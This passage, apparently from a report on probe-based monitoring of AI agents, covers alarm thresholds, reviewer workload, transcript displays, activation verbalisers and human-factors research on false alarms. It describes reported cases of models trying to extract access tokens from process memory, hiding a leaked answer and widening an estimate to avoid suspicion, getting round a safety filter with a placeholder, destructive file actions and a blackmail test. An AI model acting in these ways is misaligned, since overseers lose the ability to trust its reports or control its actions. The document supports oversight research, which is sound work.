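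For token scores, a developer could combine these ideas with merging:

1. Open an event when the score rises above a high threshold, H.
2. Keep the event open until the score falls below a lower threshold, L.
3. Join two events if fewer than m tokens lie between them.
4. Discard any event shorter than d tokens.

Take this invented series of 20 token scores, with H = 0.8, L = 0.5, m = 4 and d = 3:

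0.20, 0.30, 0.85, 0.70, 0.90, 0.60, 0.82, 0.40, 0.30, 0.88, 0.75, 0.30, 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.95, 0.20, 0.10

| Rules applied | Events, by token number |
|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.8 | 3; 5; 7; 10; 18 |
| Deadband | 3–7; 10–11; 18 |
| Deadband and merging | 3–11; 18 |
| Deadband, merging and minimum length | 3–11 |

The single threshold produces five events. The deadband reduces these to three by keeping the first event open through the dips to 0.70 and 0.60. Merging then joins the first two remaining events, which are separated by only two tokens. The last event starts at token 18, after a gap of six tokens, so it stays separate, and the minimum length rule removes it.

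The discarded event has the highest score in the series. If token 18 were part of the account number in a fraudulent transfer, the cleaned-up display would omit the one token that mattered. The IChemE Safety Centre treats brief alarms in a plant as a sign of faulty hardware or missing filters. The level in a large tank can't rise and fall within a second, but a token score can change completely from one word to the next, so a brief event can be real. A developer could exempt tool calls that move money or change permissions from the minimum length, or keep any event whose score exceeds a second, much higher threshold.

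A stricter delay rule that required two consecutive scores above 0.8 to open an event would have produced no events in this series. The order of the rules also matters, because applying the minimum length before merging would discard tokens 10 and 11 and leave an event that ends at token 7.

Merging can also hide a short real event inside a long false one. With m = 7, the series becomes a single event from token 3 to token 18. A reviewer who reads the beginning and finds a harmless discussion of malware may dismiss the whole event, including the transfer at the end. The display should therefore show the position of each peak within an event, and the developer may want to stop events from merging across separate tool calls.

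These rules reduce the number of marks a reviewer sees on a transcript, but they don't necessarily reduce the number of transcripts to review. The company already raises at most one alarm per episode. If it sent a separate notice for every crossing and each flagged episode had five crossings, reviewers would receive 535 notices about the same 107 episodes. A developer who uses the rules to decide whether an episode raises an alarm has to recalibrate the threshold.

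### Why waiting times grow so quickly

Reading 107 alarms at 15 minutes each takes 26.75 hours. The five reviewers have 27.5 hours between them, so their utilisation, the share of available time that the work takes up, is 97%. This leaves time for only three more readings a day. If a busy day leaves 30 alarms unread, the team will need about ten average days to catch up. With 88 alarms a day, it would have time for 22 more readings and could catch up in about a day and a half.

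A standard queueing model gives the average wait before a reviewer opens an alarm. It assumes that alarms arrive at random during working hours, that review times vary widely around 15 minutes and that all five reviewers draw from one queue. If C is the probability that all five are busy when an alarm arrives, then:

average wait = C × 330 / (110 − alarms per day)

The wait is in minutes, and 330 is the number of minutes in the reviewers' working day. As the number of alarms approaches 110, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit.

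| Alarms per day | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 88 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 99 | 90% | 23 minutes |
| 107 | 97% | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 109 | 99% | 5 hours 23 minutes |

Increasing alarms from 99 to 107 a day more than quadruples the wait. The waits are long-run averages, and a real queue near full capacity could take weeks to reach them. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long but would rise just as steeply. Above 110 alarms a day, the wait has no stable average. At the 157 alarms a day considered earlier, 235 alarms would be unread after five days.

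The table compares three ways the company can shorten the wait, each chosen to bring utilisation down to about 80%. The higher threshold lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.8%, and we assume it also lowers the detection rate from 70% to 66%.

| Change | Alarms per day | Review capacity | Average wait | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107 | 110 | 1 hour 43 minutes | None |
| Sixth reviewer | 107 | 132 | 7 minutes | One more salary |
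| Higher threshold | 87 | 110 | 7 minutes | 0.4 more harmful episodes missed per day |
| Reviews of 12.5 minutes | 107 | 132 | 8 minutes | 15 seconds per step instead of 18 |

All three give almost the same wait, so the choice depends on what each one loses. The higher threshold misses about 12 more harmful episodes a month. Shorter reviews would miss more than that if reviewers overlooked more than about one extra real alarm in 17. A manager could easily fail to notice this loss, because shorter reviews improve every number on a workload report. The second-stage filter described earlier would have a larger effect than any of these changes, cutting the queue to 49 episodes a day and utilisation to 45%.

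Reading the urgent alarms first also helps. Suppose the company keeps its 107 alarms and five reviewers but opens high-priority alarms before medium ones, and medium before low. With the 80/15/5 split, high-priority alarms wait about three minutes on average, medium ones about four and low ones a little over two hours. The total delay is the same, but nearly all of it falls on the low-priority alarms.

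### Where the comparison with a control room fails

In a running plant, a slow response to an alarm can turn a fault into an explosion. A finished transcript doesn't change, so for many offline reviews a wait of two hours or even two days makes no difference, and hiring a sixth reviewer to prevent it would be wasteful. Delay does matter when an agent is still working, when stolen passwords still work or when a payment can still be cancelled. It also matters if each alarm halts the agent. At 97% utilisation, without priorities, each halted agent would be idle for nearly two hours, including the review, and about 93% of them would have done nothing wrong.

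Reading time also makes the limit on peak rates unusable. According to Chemical Engineering, ten alarms in ten minutes are possible for short periods if the alarms are simple, but one reviewer would need two and a half hours to read ten transcripts. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks suit large plants with central control rooms and that other industries need to set their own.

The response to a probe alarm is also harder to define. HSE repeats EEMUA's advice that the written response to a safety-related alarm should be simple, obvious and always the same. "Decide whether this agent meant to mislead the customer" does not meet that standard, as "close the valve" would. Even in a well-designed plant, HSE typically assumes that operators fail to respond correctly one time in ten, and the lowest failure rate it would accept, with exceptional care, is one in a hundred. Judging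 a transcript is probably harder than responding to a gauge, but even at one in ten, reviewers would fail to respond correctly to an average of 0.7 of the company's seven real alarms a day.

Operators also usually find out whether they were right, because the temperature either falls or keeps rising. A reviewer who dismisses an alarm, however, usually hears nothing more about it, and a harmful episode dismissed by mistake looks the same in the records as a harmless one.

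## Showing the scores inside a long transcript

A reviewer at the invented company who opens a flagged episode has 15 minutes to judge 50 steps. The display has to lead the reviewer from the alarm to the few lines that matter, and then to enough of the surrounding text for a fair verdict. The advice below on layout and scales rests on arithmetic and invented examples. The other evidence comes from Anthropic's case studies of its own models, tests of automatic explanations against known text, and software makers' documentation. None of it measures whether a display helped reviewers reach better verdicts.

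### From the whole episode to a single token

A display can have four levels, each opening from the one above:

1. A timeline covers the whole episode, with one horizontal lane per probe.
2. A list of flagged events gives the step, the probe, the peak score and the nearest tool call.
3. Clicking on an event opens the passage around it, with the user's original request fixed at the top.
4. Within the passage, colour marks the tokens that scored high.

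The timeline also needs a lane showing the type of text, so that the reviewer can tell the agent's own reasoning and tool calls from the results it only read. Each added probe lane raises the chance of a false alarm, as each added step does. If 20 independent probes each have an unusually high peak in 1% of harmless episodes, about 18% of harmless episodes will have a false alarm in at least one lane. It may be better to show the lane that raised the alarm and a few that are always shown, and collapse the rest.

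The horizontal axis can count tokens or steps. If it counts tokens, a 60,000-token log file takes up 30% of a 200,000-token timeline, while a 60-token payment is too narrow to see. Giving every step the same width makes the payment visible. On a timeline 1,000 columns wide, each of 50 steps then gets 20 columns.

### Keeping short peaks visible

If a timeline's horizontal axis counts tokens, fitting 200,000 tokens into 1,000 columns puts 200 tokens in each column, and the software has to reduce their scores to one height. Suppose three tokens in a column score 0.95 and the other 197 score 0.05. The mean is 0.064, so on a lane 100 pixels high the column is only about one pixel taller than if every token scored 0.05. Drawing only every 200th token has a 1.5% chance of showing one of the three high scores. Taking the maximum draws the column at 0.95.

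Zooming in raises the average score of the column containing the peak only slowly. With 20,000 tokens on the screen, that column averages 0.185. The average reaches 0.95 only when a column covers three tokens or fewer, so the reviewer would have to know where the peak was to zoom in far enough to see it.

Plotting each column's maximum also preserves chance spikes, as it does in pooling. If one harmless token in 1,000 scores above 0.8, independently of the others, about 180 of the 1,000 columns will have a spike. The developer can draw the mean as a dark band inside a paler band for the maximum. A pale spike above a low dark band means only a few tokens scored high, and a tall dark band means most tokens in the passage did.

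### A scale that means the same in every episode

Raw scores from different probes are hard to compare. Take an invented episode with two lanes:

| | Deception probe | Rule-breaking probe |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in this episode | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Harmless calibration episodes that reached this score | 120 of 1,000 | 4 of 1,000 |

A reviewer going by raw scores would start with the deception probe, although about one in eight harmless episodes scores that high. The rule-breaking score is lower but much rarer among harmless episodes. A display could therefore label each peak with the share of harmless episodes that reach it, and space the scale so that 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 are equally far apart. On an ordinary percentile scale, the last two would nearly overlap.

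The display has to compare a peak score with the peaks of whole harmless episodes, because a score that is rare among tokens can be common among episodes. On average, a harmless episode of 20,000 tokens contains about 20 tokens that score above the 99.9th percentile of harmless tokens. The size of the calibration set also limits how rare a peak can be labeled. With 299 harmless episodes, the label can be at most "rarer than 1 in 100".

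A rare score can still be a false alarm, and about 14 in 15 of the company's alarms are false. Printing that figure beside the score might stop a reviewer from reading "99th percentile" as "99% likely to be harmful".

The scale should also stay fixed from one episode to the next. If the software stretches each lane to fit its own highest and lowest scores, a harmless episode with scores between 0.02 and 0.08 will look as dramatic as one with scores between 0.05 and 0.95. Similarly, if the darkest shade starts at the 99th percentile of each transcript's own scores, every 20,000-token transcript will have 200 dark tokens, whether or not anything went wrong.

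*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) uses red in its illustrations for increased activation and blue for decreased activation. Two colours suit a quantity that can rise above or fall below a meaningful zero. For a probe score between 0 and 1, one colour that darkens from white is enough, and colour-blind reviewers can read it. It would take experiments with readers to learn whether colouring helps people find faults at all.

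### Which moment to open first

In one coding session that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview had to submit a signed code change but lacked the credentials. When it reported this, the user objected that it had managed before. The model then inspected another process, searched for access tokens, read the code that handled credentials, and tried to extract tokens from the process's memory. A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the process and grew stronger when it searched the memory. Another feature, for unsafe code, peaked when the model suggested tools for copying the memory.

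The scores below are invented to fit that account, with an alarm threshold of 0.8.

| Step | What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Reports that it lacks the credentials | 0.10 |
| 12 | Considers the user's objection | 0.15 |
| 13 | Inspects another process | 0.70 |
| 14 | Searches files for access tokens | 0.82 |
| 15 | Reads the code that handles credentials | 0.78 |
| 16 | Plans to copy the process's memory | 0.94 |
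| 17 | Runs the command | 0.66 |

A developer could open the transcript at any of five places:

| Moment | Step | Context the reviewer needs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps before the rise | 11–12 | The original request | Nothing suspicious has happened yet |
| Largest rise | 13 | The step before, to see what changed | May be an innocent change of subject |
| First crossing | 14 | The steps since the rise | Moves whenever the threshold changes |
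| Peak | 16 | The next tool call | May be a plan that the agent abandons |
| Tool call with consequences | 17 | The user's permission and the call's result | Needs a list of risky calls, and the score may be low |

The tool call is probably the best default, because the reviewer usually has to decide what to do about an action. The display can mark the peak and the first crossing nearby. Steps 11 and 12 also matter to the verdict, because someone has to decide whether the user's objection amounted to permission. When an alarm comes from a cumulative sum, the display should also mark the step where the sum last rose above zero.

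A fixed window, such as two steps on either side, will often be too narrow, because earlier context changed many of the labels in Hollinsworth and colleagues' test. The permission that makes a payment legitimate may be 30 steps back, so the original request should stay on the screen.

### Showing passages that raised no alarm

Passages with low scores can change the meaning of those with high ones. In another session that Anthropic describes, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious.

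Features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, but no concerning features were active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the leak was an accident. A reviewer who saw only the high-scoring passage would find the concealment but might also conclude that the agent had gone looking for the answer. Low scores are weak evidence of innocence because probes miss things, but here the reviewer can also check the wording of the search.

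Unflagged passages may also help the reviewer catch what the probe missed in the same episode. If five of 50 steps are harmful and the probe flagged none of them, two randomly chosen steps have a 19% chance of including at least one. The reviewer would probably find more harmful steps if shown every tool call that moves money, deletes data or changes permissions, whatever its score. The display should also include the agent's final report so the reviewer can compare it with what the agent did. Reading three flagged passages of five steps each, at 40 seconds a step, takes ten minutes, which leaves five minutes of a 15-minute review for this additional material.

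### The figures for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's figures for the episodes that its monitoring pipeline flagged show a transcript excerpt on the left and a description of the SAE feature on the right. The description includes the passages from a large dataset on which the feature is most active and the words that it makes the model most or least likely to write next. Readers can use these to check whether a name such as "strategic manipulation" fits the feature.

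This format explains one example well, but a reviewer also needs to know how active the feature was in the rest of the episode, which the excerpt doesn't show. The strongest examples in a dataset may also differ from passages where the feature is only moderately active, so it would help to add a few harmless passages from the company's own agents where the feature was about as active as in the flagged one.

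In the search for grading criteria, the excerpt contains the commands the model used to look for files about scoring. The feature helps the reviewer find these commands, but the commands are the evidence. The reviewer still has to read on, because a model can find the criteria without using them to cheat.

The emptied files are harder to judge from an excerpt. The user had asked the agent to delete the files, but it had no deletion tool, so it planned to overwrite them with nothing. A reviewer who sees only that plan, next to a feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", could mistake it for deliberate damage. An emotive label can make such a case look worse than it is, so a display might use the label "similar to passages about guilt" and link to the passages.

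Anthropic's third case uses emotion vectors, which are directions researchers find by comparing activations on stories about characters feeling different emotions. The researchers compared the steps just before a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, with steps before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, vectors for positive emotions were more active before destructive actions and those for negative emotions less active. Adding vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" to the activations also made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, which suggests that the vectors affect its behaviour.

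This is a difference between group averages, and Anthropic did not test it as an alarm. A clear difference in averages can be nearly useless for judging a single episode. Suppose a "calm" score averages 0.55 before destructive actions and 0.50 before harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. A threshold that flags 1% of the harmless actions would catch only about 3% of the destructive ones.

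The direction of the effect also varies. In Anthropic's tests, adding a "calm" vector reduced cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas positive emotions made destructive actions more likely in Mythos Preview, so a lane labelled "calm" would not have one fixed meaning for a reviewer. Anthropic also found that a "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5 rose after each failed attempt at an impossible coding task, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat had passed the tests. It suggests that spikes in desperation could serve as an early warning.

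### Putting activations into words

An activation verbaliser is a language model that reads an activation and writes a short description of it in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it together with a second model, the reconstructor, which sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of:

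error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. Their verbalisers scored between 0.6 and 0.8. They first train both models on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activation, which keeps the descriptions readable.

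The descriptions can reveal things that a list of probe names would miss. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method supported this. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

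However, training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not its claims are true. Verbalisers therefore confabulate, for example by naming a particular king when the text only mentions his dynasty. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check descriptions from four publicly released verbalisers against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. These figures may overstate the error, because a correct claim about what the model was about to write could count as unsupported. The descriptions also contained real information, since another model could use them to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

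In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether one released verbaliser's descriptions could separate true claims from false ones, using its reconstructor in place of a human reader. The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It beat a version with a single false claim in about 60% of 35 cases, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï regards this as an upper limit for human readers, who can't compare a description with the activation.

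Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens. A display could describe five or ten tokens around an event and list only the themes that recur, labeled as a model's guesses.

The compute required also limits where a developer can use verbalisers. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 20,000-token episode would produce 10 million tokens of text. The researchers consider it impractical to cover a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens in full. Random sampling takes less compute but can miss the passage that matters. A sample of 50 random tokens from the episode has only a 14% chance of including any part of a 60-token passage. In a blackmail test, the researchers' 50-token samples detected less awareness of being tested than the model openly expressed in its own text. Choosing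 tokens near a probe's peak should help, though in the same test even the descriptions of tokens next to the open statements didn't mention the awareness.

### Reading about a concept or acting on it

A probe may give a high score because the agent is reading about misconduct, which is one reason Anthropic discarded some clusters of flagged transcripts. The easiest way for a reviewer to check for this is to see who wrote the high-scoring tokens. The table shows the highest score for each type of text in two invented episodes.

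| | Tool result | Agent's reasoning | Tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads about a stolen password and reports it | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Agent reads about a stolen password and uses it | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Both episodes have a maximum score of 0.92, so the reviewer can tell them apart only if the display separates the types of text. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in the blackmail test on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "desperate" vector was active while the model read an executive's desperate emails and spiked again in the model's own reasoning as it decided to blackmail him.

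A high score on the agent's own text may reflect something the agent read earlier. In a control experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) applied probes to activations from responses that made no factual claim. The probes still distinguished responses given under honest instructions from those given under deceptive ones. So if the instructions mention deception, a reviewer should be more cautious about a high deception score on the response.

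The reviewer then has to read what the agent did with the idea. A useful checklist is the grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which exclude cases where a model quotes, explains or rejects a deceptive plan, considers one and abandons it, makes an honest mistake, or writes something its audience knows is fiction. A high score can also come just before a refusal. When Anthropic strongly amplified the feature for unsafe code in the credentials session, the model more often refused to continue.

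Some actions break a rule without any clear sign that the model regarded them as wrong. In another of Anthropic's cases, a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model then left a place for the user to add the setting at launch. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. A reviewer can see that the model tried to get round a block without deciding whether it thought this was wrong. Judging the action first and leaving intent to a slower investigation avoids drawing conclusions that the scores can't support.

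### Existing transcript viewers

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes software that runs programs called scanners over stored transcripts and shows the results in a viewer. Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute built it as an open-source tool for AI safety and security teams. A scanner often uses a language model to answer a question about a transcript, such as whether the agent misreported its progress. According to Meridian Labs, when a reviewer opens a result, the viewer shows the model's explanation with links to related messages.

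Release notes from Meridian Labs (2026) list several other features that would suit probe alarms. The viewer has timelines with markers for errors and for compaction, where the system shortens earlier parts of the conversation to save space. Compaction matters to a reviewer because an agent may break an instruction that it can no longer see. Reviewers can also send colleagues a link to a particular message and apply labels, which would help collect verdicts for recalibration. An April 2026 entry describes a fix for a bug that had put error markers on every model and tool event, which shows that a display can itself produce false alarms.

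The notes, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, don't mention probe scores or activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* announces an interactive site, made with the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, for exploring verbalisers on several open models. The site is a research tool and doesn't replace a timeline of scores over a long agent run.

A developer could probably adapt Inspect Scout by writing a scanner that looks up stored probe scores and returns the flagged messages as references. This would provide the list of events and a link to each passage. The developer would still have to build the lanes of maxima, the scale based on harmless episodes, and the token colouring.

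## How false alarms, rarity and highlighting affect human attention

A display can lead a reviewer to the right passage, but the reviewer still has to decide whether it is evidence of harm. Researchers have studied similar decisions in people who watch gauges, direct aircraft, search for rare objects and read mammograms. This section draws on their laboratory experiments, field records and one large medical trial, and adds calculations for the invented company. None of the studies used agent transcripts, so their relevance depends on how closely each task resembles reviewing one.

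### When dismissing an alarm is rational

The odds are about 14 to 1 against any one of the company's alarms being real. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should escalate an alarm only if:

P(evidence if harmful) / P(evidence if harmless) > odds against harm × (cost of a needless escalation / cost of a missed harmful episode)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the transcript points to harm. Suppose an agent leaves a payment out of its final report, and this happens in 60% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, and the chance that the alarm is real rises from 6.5% to about 17%. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the ratio must be above 14 to justify escalating, so the reviewer should dismiss the alarm. If missing a harmful episode is ten times as bad as escalating needlessly, a ratio of 1.4 is enough,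 so the reviewer should escalate.

A person's decision criterion is the amount of evidence they require before judging an alarm to be real. Signal detection theory separates it from sensitivity (d′), which is how well the person can tell real alarms from false ones. In the usual model, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for real alarms and another for false ones, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The table shows what a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would do with a day's alarms.

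| Cost of a miss, relative to a needless escalation | Likelihood ratio required | Real alarms escalated, of 7 | False alarms escalated, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 14 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 14 times | 1 | 5.9 | 16 |
| 100 times | 0.14 | 6.8 | 49 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. In the first row, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall, about five a day, but dismisses most of the harmful episodes. If the company hasn't told its reviewers how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, they may well settle near that row, and each of their decisions will look sensible.

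Inattention has a different effect from a stricter criterion, which makes the reviewer escalate fewer real alarms and fewer false ones. If tiredness lowered d′ from 2 to 1 and the required ratio stayed at 1, the reviewer would escalate 4.8 real alarms instead of 5.9, and 31 false ones instead of 16. Dismissing half the alarms unread would lower both numbers, but d′ calculated from the results would also fall to about 1.2, so a manager who had the escalation rates for real and false alarms could still distinguish this from a stricter criterion.

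### Compliance and reliance

Compliance with an alarm system means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means relaxing when it is silent. A reviewer complies with the probe by treating marked passages as suspicious and relies on it by skipping unmarked ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures both as shifts in each person's decision criterion, comparing the criterion without the system to the criterion after an alarm and after silence.

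*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and the student had to press a key when it did. One group worked without help, and the other three had an automated voice alert. The researchers told students in advance if their alert was unreliable, and whether it tended towards false alarms or misses.

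| Alert | Behaviour over 80 trials | d′ | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 true alarms | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

Students whose alert gave false alarms did worse than students with no alert, even though 56% of its alarms were real, a far higher precision than the company's. They responded to 93% of the true alarms, but slowly, apparently because they checked the gauge first. They still went along with 35% of the false alarms, perhaps because reading the gauge took mental arithmetic.

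The false alarms affected reliance too. Even in trials with no alarm and no fault, these students tracked the target less accurately than those with a perfect alert, which suggests they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance. Dixon and colleagues suggest false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because people notice them more easily than misses. For a transcript reviewer, lower reliance might mean reading more of the unmarked text, which could catch faults but would leave less time for other episodes. Each group had only eight students, who responded within seconds, so these effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to transcript review.

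Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm precision (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%). Across four experiments, 256 participants did a quality-control task with an alarm system alongside other work. In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. At 90% precision, most responded to practically every alarm. At 50% or lower, most either ignored nearly all alarms or responded to a share that roughly matched the precision.

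Matching works badly. If the company's reviewers opened a random 6.5% of their alarms, they would find about one real alarm every two days and leave the other 13 real alarms from those two days unopened.

When Manzey and colleagues let participants check alarms against the underlying data, the participants ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, though a heavier workload from other tasks weakened the effect. A reviewer's job is to check alarms, so reviewers may be less likely to ignore them outright than this literature suggests, at least while the queue is manageable. However, checking a transcript takes 15 minutes and may not settle whether the alarm was correct.

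### False alarms in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers receive many false alerts. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of collision alerts at centres handling cruising aircraft, and 91% of low-altitude warnings, were nuisance alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts judged 313 of 315 collision alerts from a West African system to be false, which is a precision of 0.6%, about a tenth of the company's precision.

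*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), the best field study of how false alerts affect controllers, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts, 47% of them false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more ignored alerts, slower responses to true ones or more aircraft flying too close together. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

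That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. Controllers already follow the aircraft on their screens, so an alert mostly confirms or contradicts something they know. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment had to stop tracking a target and work out a gauge reading. A reviewer who opens an unfamiliar episode is more like the students in this respect, because the alarm is often the first thing the reviewer learns about the episode. Nobody assigned the facilities their false-alarm rates, so the facilities may also have differed in other ways that hid an effect.

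Studies of drivers also disagree about whether false alarms reduce compliance. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warning sounds once the researchers added false alarms, even when the warnings were fairly reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which compliance fell as false alarms increased, and others in which it hardly changed. The alternative source of information matters here too, because a driver can see the road and may not need the warning.

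A developer would learn more from recording which alarms reviewers open, how long they read and what they decide than from asking them whether they trust the probe. Wiczorek and Manzey note in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* that researchers have had trouble confirming the common theory that an alarm system's reliability changes behaviour by changing trust.

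### The low-prevalence effect

People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when each one is just as easy to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it has replicated well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that drew attention to it, in which lowering the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the hit rate, corrected for false alarms, was 58% when half the trials had a target and 40% when a tenth did.

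*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of trials had a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their criterion became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect in psychology. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not change reliably.

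The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may reflect selective publication. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices, so experience alone may not prevent the shift in reviewers.

Under the formula above, a stricter criterion is best when targets are rare and both mistakes are equally bad. But they aren't equally bad in luggage screening, cancer screening or most reviews of agents. Searchers may also give up sooner when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues describe the leading account of the effect, in which searchers use one threshold for calling something a target and another for ending the search. A reviewer might therefore read the suspicious passage and dismiss it, or stop before reaching it. Reading times and scroll positions could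 help a developer tell which happened.

Reviewers are affected by how common harmful episodes are in their queue. The second-stage filter raises the share from 6.5% to about 17.5%, so it may improve reviewers' judgement as well as reducing their workload. Only 0.03% of the randomly sampled unflagged episodes are harmful, a lower share than in almost any of these experiments. If reviewers overlook 30% of the harmful episodes in that sample, the estimate of how many the probe misses will be 30% too low on average.

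Reading a transcript for 15 minutes is quite unlike looking at an image for a few seconds, because the reviewer has to work out things such as whether a payment was authorised, and may change their mind several times. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* is slightly closer to transcript review, since participants searched continuously instead of judging separate images. They missed the rarer of two targets more often and found it more slowly. Tiredness should have affected both targets, so the difference probably came from rarity.

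### Feedback and other remedies

Telling people after every trial whether they were right makes the low-prevalence effect worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in criterion was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments with such feedback than in those without. Most of the feedback confirms that no target was there, which teaches people not to expect one. Experiments on road hazards and on identifying cancerous blood cells found the bias only when participants received feedback.

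Without feedback, people can also drift the other way: in some tasks where participants sorted items one at a time, they began to count milder cases as targets once clear ones became rare. A reviewer who hasn't seen a stolen password for weeks might start escalating slightly misleading progress reports. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drift of this kind in visual search, so it may depend on how vague the category is, and "deceptive behaviour" is fairly vague.

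The effect might be weaker because reviewers get no feedback on dismissals. But they still see their own verdicts, nearly all of which would be "harmless" if they judged every alarm correctly. Printing the alarm's precision beside each score, as suggested in the previous section, could also make reviewers require more evidence before confirming an alarm. Developers who print the precision should probably also state how much harm a miss could cause.

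Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback between long blocks with few targets and none. People became more willing to report a target, and this lasted into the next long block.
- Schwark and colleagues told participants that some of their correct "nothing here" answers were misses. This increased detection, but an employer could hardly lie to its reviewers about their mistakes for long.
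- Kunar and colleagues exaggerated misses in the feedback after each block of a mammogram task. Participants overcorrected and became too willing to report cancer.
- *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduced the effect.

The first three remedies mainly change the criterion, so reviewers would escalate more false alarms along with more real problems. With so many false alarms in the queue, even a small shift could add a lot of work. Raising sensitivity takes other changes, such as more time, better context or a second reader. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Seeded transcripts are the equivalent of catch trials, and may be more useful for measuring reviewers' performance than for improving it.

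### Vigilance over a long day

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for rare signals over a long period, and it tends to decline with time on task. The classic experiments used brief signals, such as a faint tone or flicker, which an observer could miss through a moment's inattention. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

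A finished transcript also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who loses concentration can go back. Rules drawn from studies of radar operators, such as taking a break every half hour, may therefore not apply. Someone approving an agent's actions live, with a few seconds for each, is in a situation much closer to the classic experiments.

The company's reviewers each read for five and a half hours a day and receive about 1.4 real alarms. Their attention seems likely to decline somewhat by the afternoon, but the vigilance experiments can't show by how much. To measure the decline, a developer would need to randomise the order of the queue. If reviewers read the highest scores first, as they often should, most real alarms will come in the morning, and the escalation rate will fall in the afternoon even if reviewers aren't tired.

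### Alarms that state a likelihood

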